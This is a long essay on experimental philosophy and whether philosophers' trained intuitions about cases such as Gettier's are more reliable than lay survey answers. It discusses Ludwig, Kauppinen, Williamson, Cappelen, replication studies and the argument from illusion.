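Ludwig has another objection, which would stand even if philosophers' intuitions were no better than anyone else's. He defines an intuition more narrowly than experimental philosophers do, as a judgement that someone makes solely because she is competent with the concepts involved. A survey answer may have another source, such as a background belief or a guess at what the researcher wants. Ludwig compares a survey to an attempt to measure gravity by sliding a disk down several ramps without knowing how steep or rough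 they are. We would learn little about gravity by averaging the times. And if two people share a concept, their intuitions in his sense must agree, so if their answers differ, at least one answer is not an intuition.

This definition makes intuitions reliable, so a philosopher has to ask whether her own verdict on Smith is an intuition. Ludwig accepts that a judgement can seem to be an intuition without being one, just as we can seem to remember something that never happened. So his definition doesn't by itself favour philosophers, and he still has to show that they answer from competence alone more often than other people do. He thinks they do, partly because they understand what the exercise is for. He considers instructing lay participants, testing them on practice cases and keeping those who do best, but says that this process, taken to its logical end, would give them an education in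 philosophy. That overstates the difficulty, since Machery and colleagues needed only a few extra questions to exclude participants who misunderstood their stories.

In *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, Kauppinen (2007) examines what philosophers mean when they write "we would say that Smith doesn't know". Experimental philosophers take this as a prediction about the answers most people would give in a survey, but Kauppinen takes it as a claim about what people would say if they were competent with the concept, considered the case in conditions that let them avoid mistakes, and were influenced only by the meanings of the words. He calls answers that meet these conditions robust intuitions, and all other survey answers surface intuitions.

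Kauppinen's condition about meaning is the least obvious. In a study by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a programme that will raise profits, saying that he doesn't care at all that it will also harm the environment. In that version, 82% of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. One explanation is that our concept of acting intentionally is partly moral. But Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that participants simply didn't want to call the harm unintentional, because that would sound like excusing the chairman. Knobe rejects their explanation. Kauppinen argues that we can't tell who is right from the percentages alone, and that we would have to talk with participants to find out.

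Kauppinen thinks the same about a study in which Shaun Nichols described a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of participants said that the psychopath really understands that it is wrong. This seems to count against philosophers who think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Kauppinen would ask the participants whether a friend has really been convinced that eating meat is wrong if he has no inclination at all to give it up. Someone who says no may want to revise her answer about the psychopath, or explain why the two cases differ. Kauppinen calls this the old Socratic method, and he thinks a survey can't replace it, though he admits that the questioner may steer the answers.

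Part of Kauppinen's objection sets too high a standard. No experiment rules out every possible distortion, and if surveys had to, most of psychology would fail as well. He is more convincing when he says that screening participants already involves taking a view on the concept being studied. The coin-toss question that Weinberg, Nichols and Stich used was a sensible screen, but using it meant assuming that feeling sure isn't the sense of "know" that matters, and no survey had established this.

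Kauppinen also raises a dilemma about divided results. If each answer reveals the participant's concept, then the 85% and the 15% have different concepts of moral judgement and are talking past each other, which he thinks absurd. If the answers don't reveal their concepts, there was no point in asking. But answers could be imperfect evidence of a shared concept, just as several slightly inaccurate measurements are evidence of a single length. He is right that the majority may be mistaken, which is a reason to treat the 85% with caution but not to dismiss it.

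Kauppinen doesn't claim that philosophers have better intuitions, though critics of the expertise objection, including Mizrahi, usually count him among its defenders. His ideal judge is an ordinary speaker who is paying attention. On his view, philosophers may consult their own intuitions because, like everyone else, they have spent years using the relevant words and being corrected. If he is right, an experimenter could meet much of his objection by interviewing the public slowly and carefully, without training them in philosophy.

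In "Experimental Philosophy and Philosophical Intuition" (2007), Ernest Sosa argues that participants who give different answers need not disagree. They may have filled in the story differently, as readers of Gettier's story can, or attached different meanings to a word such as "knows", in which case they answered different questions. Sosa thinks that experimenters have to rule this out before they can report a conflict of intuitions. His objection doesn't strictly require philosophers to be experts.

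Training could still matter if it helps people see which question a philosopher is asking, and Schroer and Schroer argue in *Two potential problems with philosophical intuitions* that it does. They call an intuition muddled when it is about some notion other than the one under discussion, and they draw on their experience of teaching free will. Students asked whether determinism (the view that earlier events fix everything that happens) would rule out moral responsibility often confuse it with fatalism, the view that things will turn out the same whatever we do. Others imagine that in a determined world people's wishes have no effect on their actions. If participants in the surveys about determined universes made the same mistakes, some of their answers were about something other than determinism.

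The Schroers don't claim that clearing up confusion makes philosophers' intuitions reliable. It is necessary but not sufficient, and they worry that a teacher who chooses which distinctions to explain may pass on her own theory with them. Their argument also works better for topics like determinism, a technical word that participants meet for the first time in the survey, than for topics like knowledge, since everyone has used the word "know" since early childhood.

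### Which premises need evidence

These philosophers disagree about what intuitions are and how much they matter, but most of those who think training sharpens judgement could accept an argument like the following.

1. People can be better or worse at judging philosophical cases. (Empirical)
2. Studying philosophy makes people better at it. (Empirical)
3. The improvement makes trained philosophers much less prone to the errors that surveys have found in lay participants. (Empirical)
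4. Philosophers' theories rest on the case judgements of trained philosophers. (Empirical, about how philosophers work)
5. Errors in one group are good evidence of errors in another only if the two groups are alike in the relevant skill. (A principle about evidence)
6. So the errors of lay participants give us little reason to doubt the judgements on which philosophers' theories rest.

Premise 5 is the only one we could hope to establish by reflection alone, and it is hard to dispute. Premise 1 is empirical but fairly safe, since small children do badly at these tasks and people who skim the story do worse than people who read it.

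Philosophers' frequent appeals to what "we" would say weaken premise 4. Kauppinen observes that this "we" has to include people who hold no theory, because otherwise the intuitions couldn't serve as neutral evidence between theories. A philosopher who supports her theory by claiming that ordinary speakers would agree with it can't then dismiss them as untrained. She could appeal instead to what they would say on careful reflection, as Kauppinen does, but then her evidence would no longer be the judgement of experts.

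Most of the dispute is about premises 2 and 3, which are easy to confuse. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* reports that Witold Hensel and colleagues followed philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years to test a claim close to premise 2, and found that their data fitted at best the weakest of its three versions. Even clear support for premise 2 would leave premise 3 open. A philosopher might be better than the public at noticing that a story is ambiguous, yet just as likely to change her verdict when she reads the stories in a different order.

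### Who has to provide the evidence

In 2010, few people had tested premise 3 on philosophers, and the argument turned to which side had to produce the evidence. *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander 2010) argues that defenders of the expertise objection must produce it. As Mizrahi restates the demand, defenders have to show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are better in ways that bear on whether they are true. The second requirement matters because training can change people's intuitions without making them more accurate.

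Gonnerman and colleagues consider three things that philosophical training might provide: richer concepts, a command of established theories, and practical skill in handling hypothetical cases. They find no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers from the errors in question. They also draw on psychological research suggesting that people are poor at guessing which kinds of training produce real expertise. According to the Schroers' summary, one review found little sign of expertise among psychiatrists, stockbrokers and people who administer lie detector tests, despite their long training and experience. If that is right, philosophers' long training is weaker evidence of expertise than we might expect.

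Williamson replied in "Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof" (2011) that Gonnerman and colleagues had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He argues that when a task is characteristic of a discipline, we shouldn't use untrained people's performance to predict trained people's unless we have specific evidence that the training makes no substantial difference. He thinks this applies to philosophy because it is in most respects a normal academic discipline. His critics admit that studying philosophy improves people's informal arguments and their close reading of texts, and he asks why judging thought experiments should be an exception. He dismisses their evidence on this as "a few vague and casual claims".

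Kauppinen and Ludwig also put the burden of proof on the experimenters. Kauppinen wants them to produce a neutral test of who is competent with a concept. In their 2004 paper on names, Machery and his co-authors voiced the suspicion that philosophers' training merely reinforces the intuitions their teachers approve of. Ludwig replies that every discipline, including mathematics, involves intense training, and that anyone who says it has corrupted philosophers is making an empirical claim and needs evidence. This is fair, but Ludwig's own claim that philosophers' responses are more reliable is just as empirical.

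An agreed rule for who must prove what would help. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, looks to the law for one and finds that the candidates fail, whether they assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it or by the consequences of being wrong. A rule based on form would fail here because the burden would depend on how we describe the dispute. If whoever makes the positive claim must prove it, Williamson has to prove that training helps, but we could also describe his critics as making the positive claim that lay people's errors carry over to philosophers, and then they would have to prove that.

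While the evidence is missing, we can still ask what each side is entitled to conclude. Williamson is right that a survey of the public doesn't show by itself that philosophers make the same mistakes. He is also right that philosophers needn't prove their judgement reliable before using it, since hardly anyone could meet that standard even for memory or eyesight. But a philosopher who answers a specific finding by saying "I am trained, so this doesn't apply to me" needs some support for the claim that her training protects her. The principle about disciplines doesn't provide it, because it gives us a reason not to assume that she is like the public but no reason to assume that she is better. Williamson also thinks that thought experiments draw on everyday abilities, which makes it less strange to learn about philosophers from other people than it would be to learn about radiologists from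 their patients.

The claim by Gonnerman and colleagues holds in a similarly limited form. Anyone who relies on premises 2 and 3 has to defend them, but even if nobody has yet done so, philosophers may still be better at judging cases than the public. Suppose a philosopher thinks there is about an even chance that her training protects her from order effects, and then learns that a verdict she relies on changes with order among lay participants. She should now think there is roughly an even chance that it changes among philosophers too. That isn't enough reason to give up the verdict, but it is good reason to test it, particularly if her theory depends on it and a test is easy to run.

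Those odds are enough for the moderate version of the variation argument but not for Machery's radical version. To suspend judgement about most philosophical cases, we would need evidence about philosophers themselves, not just evidence of errors they may or may not share.

Mizrahi thinks the dispute over the burden of proof is now futile, because several studies have found that irrelevant factors sway philosophers too. But the four studies he describes all concern free will or moral judgement, so they don't show whether training protects philosophers when they judge what someone knows or whom a speaker is talking about.

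## The reply that experimenters supply the training

One reply to Fine is that reading evidence does take training, but the experimenters have it. In March 2012 a reader commenting on Leiter Reports pointed out that experimental philosophers don't ask the public to run their experiments or interpret the results. In this reader's version of the comparison, the participants' answers are the X-ray, and the experimenter is the person who knows how to read it. The reader wrote that the experimenter reaches accurate conclusions about common sense "when things are going well".

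Fine compared the participant to a radiologist, who looks at a case and judges what is there. On this reply, the participant is more like the patient, and the experimenter is the radiologist. A patient usually can't interpret her own X-ray, but that doesn't make it less informative. Likewise, a confused answer needn't spoil a survey if the experimenter can spot the confusion, much as a radiologist can often tell that a patient moved.

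### Reading the answers about Universe A

The reply depends on what the experimenter's skill consists of, and Nichols and Knobe's study of moral responsibility is a useful example. In that study, 86% of participants denied that anyone in a determined universe (Universe A) could be fully responsible, but only 28% denied that Bill, who burns his family to death there, could be. According to Sytsma and colleagues, the study had only 41 participants, and each answered only one of the two questions.

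Someone who saw only one of these figures would wrongly conclude either that most people think determinism rules out responsibility or that most people think it doesn't. Nichols and Knobe could conclude more because they assigned people to the two questions at random, which made it unlikely that the people with stricter moral views would all land in one group. Luck could still explain the gap, but a statistical calculation shows that with about twenty people in each group, a gap of 58 points would turn up by luck roughly once in a thousand studies.

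It is harder to tell why the answers differ, because the question about Bill both concerns a particular person and describes something horrifying. Nichols and Knobe therefore also compared an act that provokes little emotion with one that provokes a lot. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2021) reports that 23% of participants held the person responsible for the milder act and 64% for the more upsetting one. Nichols and Knobe suggested that emotion might explain why people sometimes blame a person whose actions were determined. But when Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined several unpublished repetitions of the experiment, emotion accounted for only 1% of the variation in people's answers, and Knobe accepts that this is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. So trained experimenters misread a result, and others corrected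 them by collecting more data.

The experimenter also has to notice when people have answered a different question. Schroer and Schroer list several other confusions about determinism. Some of their students confuse it with the claim that nobody can create her own character from nothing. Others may reject the idea that nobody is responsible because they think it would mean releasing dangerous criminals, though we could still lock them up to protect ourselves. An experimenter can avoid some of this by leaving out the word "determinism", as Nahmias and colleagues did when they described a universe that replays the same events. She can also ask whether Bill's wishes have any effect on what he does, and exclude the answers of people who say no. She has to know the debate about free will to choose these checks, so her philosophical training matters as well as her statistics.

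### Testing a theory on its friends

If experimenters have all this training, one might ask why they don't just consult their own intuitions. Hitchcock's comment about testing Prozac on its maker's executives suggests an answer. The executives may understand the drug better than any patient, but they want it to work. Hitchcock asks why we should test philosophical theories on the intuitions of their proponents and opponents. A philosopher who has defended a theory of knowledge for twenty years can often tell which verdict on a new case would help her before she has finished reading it. Consulting her opponents as well doesn't solve the problem, because they can also tell which verdict would help her.

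Hitchcock had submitted a paper on the subject a year before he wrote this comment. In *Thought Experiments, Real Experiments, and the Expertise Objection* (2012), he critically examines the claim that philosophers have expertise like that of mathematicians or physicists, which would let them disregard everyone else's judgements.

The philosophy of pain shows what can happen when a theorist does his own testing. Philosophers commonly hold that a pain can't exist unless someone feels it, and some add that this is the ordinary view. Christopher Hill wrote in 2009 that he had asked people whether an injured soldier might be in severe pain despite saying he wasn't, and that all of them were inclined to dismiss the idea as absurd. Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma, who also co-wrote the Stanford entry, gave 57 people a short story about soldiers who keep fighting with serious injuries, deny feeling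 any pain, and report severe pain after the battle. Asked to choose between two descriptions, 70.2% said the soldier has a pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, and the rest said he has no pain.

If Hill was talking to students or colleagues, they may have guessed which answer he expected. But the survey has a weakness too. Hill's soldier simply denies being in pain, whereas the soldiers in the survey later report that they are. A reader might assume the writer included this detail for a reason, and conclude that the pain was there all along. She might also take "has a pain" to mean "has an injury that is going to hurt". Her answer would then reflect how people ordinarily interpret what they are told, rather than a belief that pains can exist unfelt. Reuter and Sytsma ran many such studies, including four based on Hill's example, and other researchers still dispute what the studies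 show.

The drug comparison also has a limit. Prozac treats depression, so how patients feel is much of what the trial is meant to measure. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, researchers would use a gauge rather than ask patients to guess their readings. Ordinary people's answers are like the depressed patients' reports if a theory is about the ordinary concept of pain, but they may be more like guesses about blood pressure if it is about what pain or knowledge is.

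Hitchcock's argument also does not show that the judges should be untrained. In many drug trials, radiologists assess the films without knowing which patients took the drug. The equivalent in philosophy would be trained judges who don't know which theory a case is about. This would be difficult with Gettier's own cases, since nearly everyone with a philosophy degree has seen them, but it could work with new ones.

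### When training brings a theory with it

Even a philosopher with nothing to gain may have intuitions shaped by her training. Another reader of Leiter's blog worried that intuitions are "unreliable data, or not data at all". On this view, untrained intuitions are poor data because experiments suggest that they vary with minor details of context. But experts' intuitions will reflect whatever theories the experts already hold, so we can't use them as independent evidence to choose between theories.

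Logicians who study defeasible reasoning have the same difficulty. In this kind of reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion, as when we infer that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. Logicians often test their formal systems by asking what seems to follow in particular examples. In *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* (2002), Henry Prakken describes logicians' intuitions as "hopelessly corrupted by overexposure to formalism". Yet untrained people often misunderstand the patterns of reasoning, and teaching them the patterns passes on the logicians' bias. Prakken recommends looking for an underlying pattern in people's intuitions instead of relying on them directly, which is close to what an experimenter does with a set of answers.

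The Schroers look for signs of this bias in disagreements among professionals. Suppose two philosophers both understand determinism and don't confuse it with fatalism. One finds it obvious that a person could still be responsible if determinism were true, and the other finds it obvious that she couldn't. Confusion doesn't explain the conflict, so the Schroers suspect that the philosophers' theories do, though they regard the disagreement as only initial evidence. Knobe's hypothesis about conflicting intuitions offers another explanation, that both philosophers have both intuitions but differ in which one prevails. Even then, a philosopher's theory might help determine which one prevails.

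An intuition that theory has shaped isn't necessarily worse. Hales's physicists have better hunches than the rest of us because they know some physics. But a philosopher who uses an intuition to support the same theory that shaped it is counting the theory as evidence for itself. A specialist in ethics who judges a new Gettier case is less open to this criticism than someone who has published a theory of knowledge.

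### Fine's own appeal to common sense

Fine's remark that common sense is the data of philosophy seems to support the experimenters, and is in tension with his warning against untutored judgements.

Another part of his interview with Marshall removes most of the tension. Fine thinks common sense or science can easily settle whether there are chairs or numbers. We are sitting on chairs, and 2 is an even prime number, so there are chairs and there are numbers. Whether chairs are real is a different question. By "real" he means, roughly, that we would have to mention them in describing reality at the most basic level. If a chair's existence consists in nothing more than atoms arranged in a certain shape, chairs exist but may not be real in this sense. Fine thinks only philosophy can settle such questions, so he can consistently trust ordinary people about whether there are chairs and distrust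 them about whether chairs are real.

Fine doesn't say on which side of his distinction verdicts on imagined cases fall. "Smith doesn't know who will get the job" applies an everyday word to a particular man, which makes it more like "there are chairs" than like a claim about what is real. If so, the distinction gives Fine little reason to exclude ordinary people's verdicts from the data, though he could still insist that it takes training to see what follows from them.

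It can also be hard to tell which of people's opinions belong to common sense. One reader of the blog objected to Fine that common sense is often wrong. We would all expect two clear liquids to make a clear mixture, for instance, but adding water to pastis, an aniseed spirit, turns it cloudy. Another reader replied that this expectation was never part of common sense, because it loses its appeal as soon as someone explains a counterexample. The belief that I am sitting on a chair keeps its appeal even after a philosopher has argued that there are only particles arranged in the shape of a chair. This seems a sensible test, but to apply it an experimenter would have to show participants the best argument against their answer and then ask them again.

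### The charge of amateur psychology

Williamson doubts that experimental philosophers are skilled at interpreting their results. In 2010 he called them "amateur experimentalists" and their field "imitation psychology". Dennett (2019), in *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?*, thinks Williamson is mainly right. In Dennett's view, philosophy at its best relates to other inquiries roughly as theoretical physics relates to experimental physics. It helps everyone formulate good questions and leaves the empirical work to other sciences. But psychologists have their own interests and often haven't run the experiments a philosophical question calls for. Sytsma and colleagues add that critics tend to single out a few early studies and don't compare them with the psychology of the same period.

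Cova and colleagues provide much better evidence about the quality of the work. From a list of 242 papers published between 2003 and 2015, they chose the most cited paper of each year and a random selection of the others. Twenty teams in eight countries then registered their plans in advance and repeated 40 of the studies. The median number of participants was 183, compared with 85 in the original studies.

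Cova and colleagues measured replication in three ways. The teams judged that 77.5% of the studies had replicated. Among studies that originally reported a statistically significant effect, 78.4% produced one again in the same direction. By a stricter test, which compares the size of the new effect with the original, the rate was 70.6%. A similar project in psychology had produced rates between 36% and 47%, depending on the measure, so the published results of experimental philosophers have held up better than those of psychologists, even if the philosophers are amateur experimenters.

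The rates varied greatly with what the researchers had studied. The effect sizes in the table below are correlations, so 0 means no effect.

| What differed between the groups | Studies | Replicated | Average original effect | Average effect when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the story or task | 31 | 90.3% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The context or presentation, with the content unchanged | 4 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
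| The people answering, such as their culture or personality | 4 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The remaining study used internet searches and had no participants. Most experimental philosophers change what happens in a story and see whether the answers change. For example, Knobe's chairman harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. In psychology, the effects of such changes also replicated better than other effects but made up a smaller share of the studies, which probably explains part of the gap in replication rates between the two fields.

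The results are less favourable to the variation argument, which relies on the kinds of effect in the last two rows. The 25% rate is based on only four studies, too few for a firm conclusion. One of the failures was the 2004 comparison of judgements about names at Rutgers and in Hong Kong, but other researchers have found the same difference, including with a clarified version of the question. In another case, the original researchers found no difference between groups and the new team found one. Still, defenders of experimental philosophy can't assume that the overall rate applies to effects of presentation and culture.

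The project also had a weakness by Hitchcock's standard, because many of those who carried it out were experimental philosophers, including Knobe and Machery, and so were to some extent testing their own field's work. Cova and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by excluding teams from studies in which they had a conflict of interest, assigning the others at random and putting the data online.

Defenders of armchair philosophy can take some comfort from the 90%. Billy Dunaway and colleagues found in 2013 that philosophers could predict some of the field's central results without running the experiments. Cova and colleagues suggest that many effects of a story's content are robust because people can partly detect them by introspection. Where that is true, a philosopher may not need a survey to know how people will respond.

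A high replication rate also doesn't show that experimenters interpret their results correctly. If most people take "has a pain" to mean "has an injury that is going to hurt", they will probably do so every time someone repeats the study. Theodore Bach raises the related objection that survey conditions are artificial and that critics of philosophers' case judgements overlook the role of reflection and discussion in those judgements. A survey of people answering alone in a few minutes could replicate every time, and the same people might still answer differently after talking the question over.

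### What people think, and whether they are right

An experimenter who avoids all these mistakes has found out what people think about the case, which is all that the reader who compared answers to an X-ray claimed for her. A well-designed survey in the Middle Ages might have found that nearly everyone believed a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. The survey would have described common sense accurately, but the belief was false. Williamson, who also starts from common sense, distinguishes common-sense knowledge from mere common-sense belief in *Doing Philosophy*. Showing that people know something takes more than a survey of what they believe.

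Fine's objection applies again here because a survey involves two judgements. The participant judges Smith's situation, and the experimenter judges what the answer shows. The experimenter's training makes the second judgement more reliable, but it can't improve the first. A radiologist can infer the condition of a bone from the film because we understand how X-rays produce the image. An experimenter can similarly infer people's concept of knowledge from their answers but, as with Fedyk's hadrons, drawing conclusions about knowledge itself requires the further assumption that the concept fits it.

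A philosopher consulting her own intuition has to make the same assumption. If a straw looks bent in water, we can take it out and check, but as one reader of the blog pointed out, we seem to have no independent way of checking an intuition about a case. This is as much a problem for Fine's radiologist as for the experimenter. A poll of mathematicians would give some evidence that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but only because mathematicians can check the proof.

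For some purposes it is enough to know what people think. Another reader observed that doctors never defend a diagnosis by saying that most people would take the blotch for a tumour, whereas philosophers often do appeal to what most people think. In the debate over free will, they hold that the side whose view conflicts with common sense carries the burden of proof. A skilled experimenter can find out whether a view conflicts with common sense.

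## The view that philosophers' skill lies in argument

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch think philosophers argue for their verdicts about cases, so it hardly matters whether philosophers' intuitions are better than the public's. Most defenders of the expertise objection, and most of their opponents in experimental philosophy, instead hold that philosophers use these intuitions as evidence.

### Looking for intuitions in the texts

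Cappelen made the case in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) and Deutsch in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015). In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen complains that nobody had checked whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence. If someone claimed that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, he argues, we would want proof before worrying about the effects. So he searched well-known papers for any of three features that theorists ascribe to intuitions: a distinctive feeling that a claim is true, a power to support other claims without needing support, and reliance only on a grasp of the concepts. He found none. He thinks philosophers who write "intuitively" are usually just hedging.

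Cappelen, in *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, adds an example from the epistemologist Stewart Cohen. Mary and John are at an airport and have an important meeting in Chicago. Another passenger, Smith, looks at his itinerary and says he knows that the flight stops there. Mary and John worry about a misprint and agree that Smith doesn't really know. Cohen uses argument to decide who is right. He first supposes that Smith is, and objects that Mary and John would then have to say that they know the plane stops in Chicago but need to check further. He then considers other answers and reaches his conclusion tentatively.

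This is a careful argument. But Cohen objects to the first answer partly because he finds it hard to make sense of what Mary and John would have to say. That looks very much like an intuition, though it is about a sentence and not about what Smith knows.

If Cappelen is right, the surveys and the expertise objection both fail, because both treat philosophy as a multiple-choice exam. The objection adds only that philosophers would get better marks. On his view, even if philosophers' answers changed with the order of the questions, we would learn only how they fill in questionnaires, which isn't how they do philosophy. He accepts Knobe's point that most of the field's experiments contribute to cognitive science, and he doesn't object to them as such. But he thinks the experimenters still have to explain why their work matters to philosophy.

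### Two readings of Gettier

Jonathan Ichikawa's *Who Needs Intuitions?* gives Gettier's paper as an apparent example of rejecting a theory because it conflicts with an intuition. The text partly fits this description. After telling the story of the ten coins, Gettier says it is "equally clear" that Smith does not know, as if readers could see this for themselves. His second case has even less commentary. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Having no idea where his friend Brown is, Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Gettier says that in these circumstances Smith does not know that his conclusion is true.

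The same passages also contain reasons. In the first case, Gettier follows the words "equally clear" immediately with the point that Smith counted the wrong man's coins. In the second, he says that Brown is in Barcelona "by the sheerest coincidence". Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, reads this as a brief argument from luck, which we can write out as follows.

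1. Smith's belief is true only because of where Brown is, and Smith has no evidence about that.
2. So, given Smith's evidence, it is a coincidence that his belief is true.
3. Nobody knows something if it is only a coincidence that her belief is true.
4. So Smith does not know.

Gettier more or less states the first two steps but leaves out the third, on which the argument most depends. Someone who favours the intuition reading can say that Gettier's remarks about coincidence only draw attention to the features that make the verdict seem right. Horvath can answer that Gettier never treats the reader's reaction as a reason to accept the verdict. Gettier's three-page paper is too short to settle which reading is right.

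Step 3 is also harder to defend than it looks. Someone who glances out of the window just as a fox runs past is lucky to have seen it, yet she knows that a fox ran past. So only some kinds of luck rule out knowledge. To say which kinds, we would probably compare her case with Smith's and with that of Darrel, who correctly names an animal among its lookalikes. If we have to decide those cases first, our judgement about Smith supports the principle about luck at least as much as the principle supports that judgement.

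### Where the arguments stop

David Chalmers, Jennifer Nado and others have replied along these lines. Arguments need premises, and if we keep asking what supports them, we will probably reach something a philosopher accepts because it seems right. Chalmers (2014), in *Intuitions in philosophy*, finds it "fairly obvious" that many philosophers, himself included, appeal to intuitions. He thinks Cappelen's three features belong to particular theories of intuition, so their absence may show only that those theories are wrong about intuitions. Weinberg (2014), in *Cappelen between rock and a hard place*, objects that one of Cappelen's tests is absurdly strict. Cappelen treats signs of puzzlement about a claim as evidence that it isn't an unsupported starting point, but even "I think, therefore I am" can puzzle people.

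A looser definition makes intuitions easy to find. In his blog post *Intuitions philosophy and experiment* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel counts a judgement as intuitive if it comes from any process other than explicit, conscious reasoning. By that standard, a reader has an intuition if she judges that Smith lacks knowledge before she can say why.

Cappelen replies that chains of reasons may well end somewhere, but they don't end at verdicts on philosophers' cases, because those verdicts draw on a great deal of other knowledge. For example, a reader may agree that someone who knows hardly anything about Feynman can still refer to him. The reader knows this from a lifetime of hearing people use names, though she couldn't list the occasions. If asked for a reason, she might add that we would blame such a speaker for saying false things about Feynman.

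Weatherson (2014), in *Centrality and Marginalisation*, uses the term Socratic knowledge for what a person will come to know once she is asked in the right way. He agrees with most of Cappelen's book, but he thinks quick reactions often bring this knowledge out. He cites a fire commander who shouted at his team to leave a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The commander realised only afterwards that the fire had been oddly quiet and his ears oddly hot. Cappelen thinks speed is irrelevant, since Kripke thought hard about his cases and expected his readers to do the same.

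Whether we call the commander's judgement an intuition matters little for the dispute about surveys. He had evidence but couldn't have said what it was, so he couldn't have checked whether something irrelevant was affecting him. A philosopher whose verdict rests on knowledge she can't state is in the same position, however slowly she thinks.

Cappelen also argues that the evidence in these cases isn't a fact about anyone's mind. If Kripke is right, the evidence against descriptivism is that John is talking about the man who stole the proof, not that we think he is. Cappelen therefore sees no use in surveying what people think. He has a good point about what philosophers cite as evidence, but it doesn't make surveys irrelevant. A driver stops because the light is red, without thinking about her eyesight. If she learns that her sunglasses make amber lights look red, she should still be less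 sure that it was red. Similarly, learning that a verdict changes with the order of the stories gives us some reason to doubt it, whether or not anyone cited an intuition.

Machery defends the surveys along these lines in his 2017 book. He agrees with Cappelen that verdicts on cases are ordinary judgements with no special source. But he thinks philosophers' cases make ordinary judgement unreliable because they are unusual, separate things that normally go together, and contain irrelevant details that are hard to ignore. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, objects that unusual cases can be very easy. If a room contains an orange elephant and seven more walk in, everyone can say how many there are. This is a fair reply to the point about unusualness. Cappelen says it also applies to Machery's other two features but leaves the details to the reader, and the extension seems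 doubtful. Gettier's story requires us to separate justified true belief from knowledge, which we rarely have to do, whereas the elephant case only requires counting.

Cappelen is more convincing when he says that experimenters should show that a text relies on an unsupported verdict before they test that verdict. Nobody knows how many texts rely on one. Horvath notes that Laurence BonJour in epistemology and Frances Kamm in ethics openly rely on intuitions, and he suspects that practice varies a good deal. If most verdicts rest on arguments, experimenters have mostly studied the wrong thing. They would need to test the premises of those arguments, such as the claim that nobody knows something by coincidence, and Horvath says that hardly anyone has done so.

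### Several skills instead of one

Even philosophers who rely on intuitions need other skills. Nado thinks philosophers are experts in devising thought experiments, working out what theories imply, and deciding which verdicts to reject or explain away. On this view, a philosopher may be no better than anyone else at judging whether Smith has knowledge and still be much better at building a theory of knowledge. But a good theorist can start from bad data, and Nado doesn't think this skill saves the expertise objection. If she is right, surveys could supply some of the data, but philosophers would still have most of the work to do.

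Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think both sides are too quick to treat philosophical skill as a single thing that either protects philosophers from bias or doesn't. They point out that different intuitions go wrong in different ways. People tend to judge others as if those others knew what they themselves know. A reader of Cohen's story has heard about the possible misprint, so she may blame Smith for ignoring a worry that never occurred to him. Verdicts on pushing someone in front of a trolley seem to depend more on emotion. A habit that corrects for one of these problems may not correct for the other.

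Philosophers also use stories for different purposes. Gettier used his to refute a theory, while the ship of Theseus mostly raises a puzzle. Egler and Ross focus on a third use, in which a philosopher examines why a story produces the verdict it does and whether to trust that verdict. Tamar Gendler did this with stories about personal identity and concluded that some are too remote from ordinary life for us to learn much from them. Proof that people misjudge a story wouldn't count against this use, since its purpose is to find such mistakes.

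Their example of a successful defence concerns A. J. Ayer's version of the argument from illusion. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Ayer reasoned that since the stick can't be both straight and bent, on at least one occasion the viewer is not directly aware of it. She must instead be aware of something that has the properties the stick only appears to have, which he called a sense-datum.

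J. L. Austin replied in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) by looking closely at the verbs "looks" and "seems". If someone says that a church seems to be Gothic, we normally take her to believe that it is. Ayer needed these verbs to describe only how things appear, without suggesting that the viewer is inclined to believe things are that way. Austin thought that mixing up the two uses caused much of the trouble.

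Decades later, Eugen Fischer and colleagues found experimental support for Austin. They analysed a large body of text and asked participants to judge how plausible various sentences were. They concluded that people infer a belief from "looks" and "seems" even when the context rules it out. Something similar happens in the riddle about a surgeon who says "I can't operate on him, he's my son" after the boy's father has died. Many people are stumped because they assume the surgeon is a man. Similarly, a reader of Ayer's example may half-assume that the viewer thinks the stick is bent. The reader has also been told that the stick is straight, so she finds it natural to conclude that the viewer is aware of something other than the stick.

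Egler and Ross conclude that Austin's skill protected philosophers from this particular bias. They call this a modest success, since it covers one method applied to one puzzle. It may be even more modest than that, because the experiments support Austin's diagnosis but don't compare people trained in his method with people who aren't. We therefore can't tell whether the training makes anyone less prone to the mistake. Ayer, Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad were all trained philosophers, and they put forward versions of the argument.

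The example also supports using surveys to study how inferences go wrong. Fischer and colleagues did this with ordinary readers, and philosophers can use the findings whether or not they are prone to the same error. If Egler and Ross are right, such studies would have to be done one puzzle at a time, and neither a survey of the public nor a degree in philosophy would settle the matter in general.

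### Always giving an argument

Horvath defended the expertise objection in 2010 but now calls intuitive expertise "largely a myth". He distinguishes two kinds of expertise that philosophers might have. Mastery is like the skill of a chess player rated 2400, who loses to a typical club player rated 1800 in about one game in 175. Immunity means only that irrelevant factors affect philosophers less than other people. He thinks experiments on philosophers count against both. He also observes that philosophers don't treat each other as masters. An amateur will usually defer to a grandmaster about a chess position, but an epistemologist as eminent as Ernest Sosa would be worried if his students didn't share his verdict on a case.

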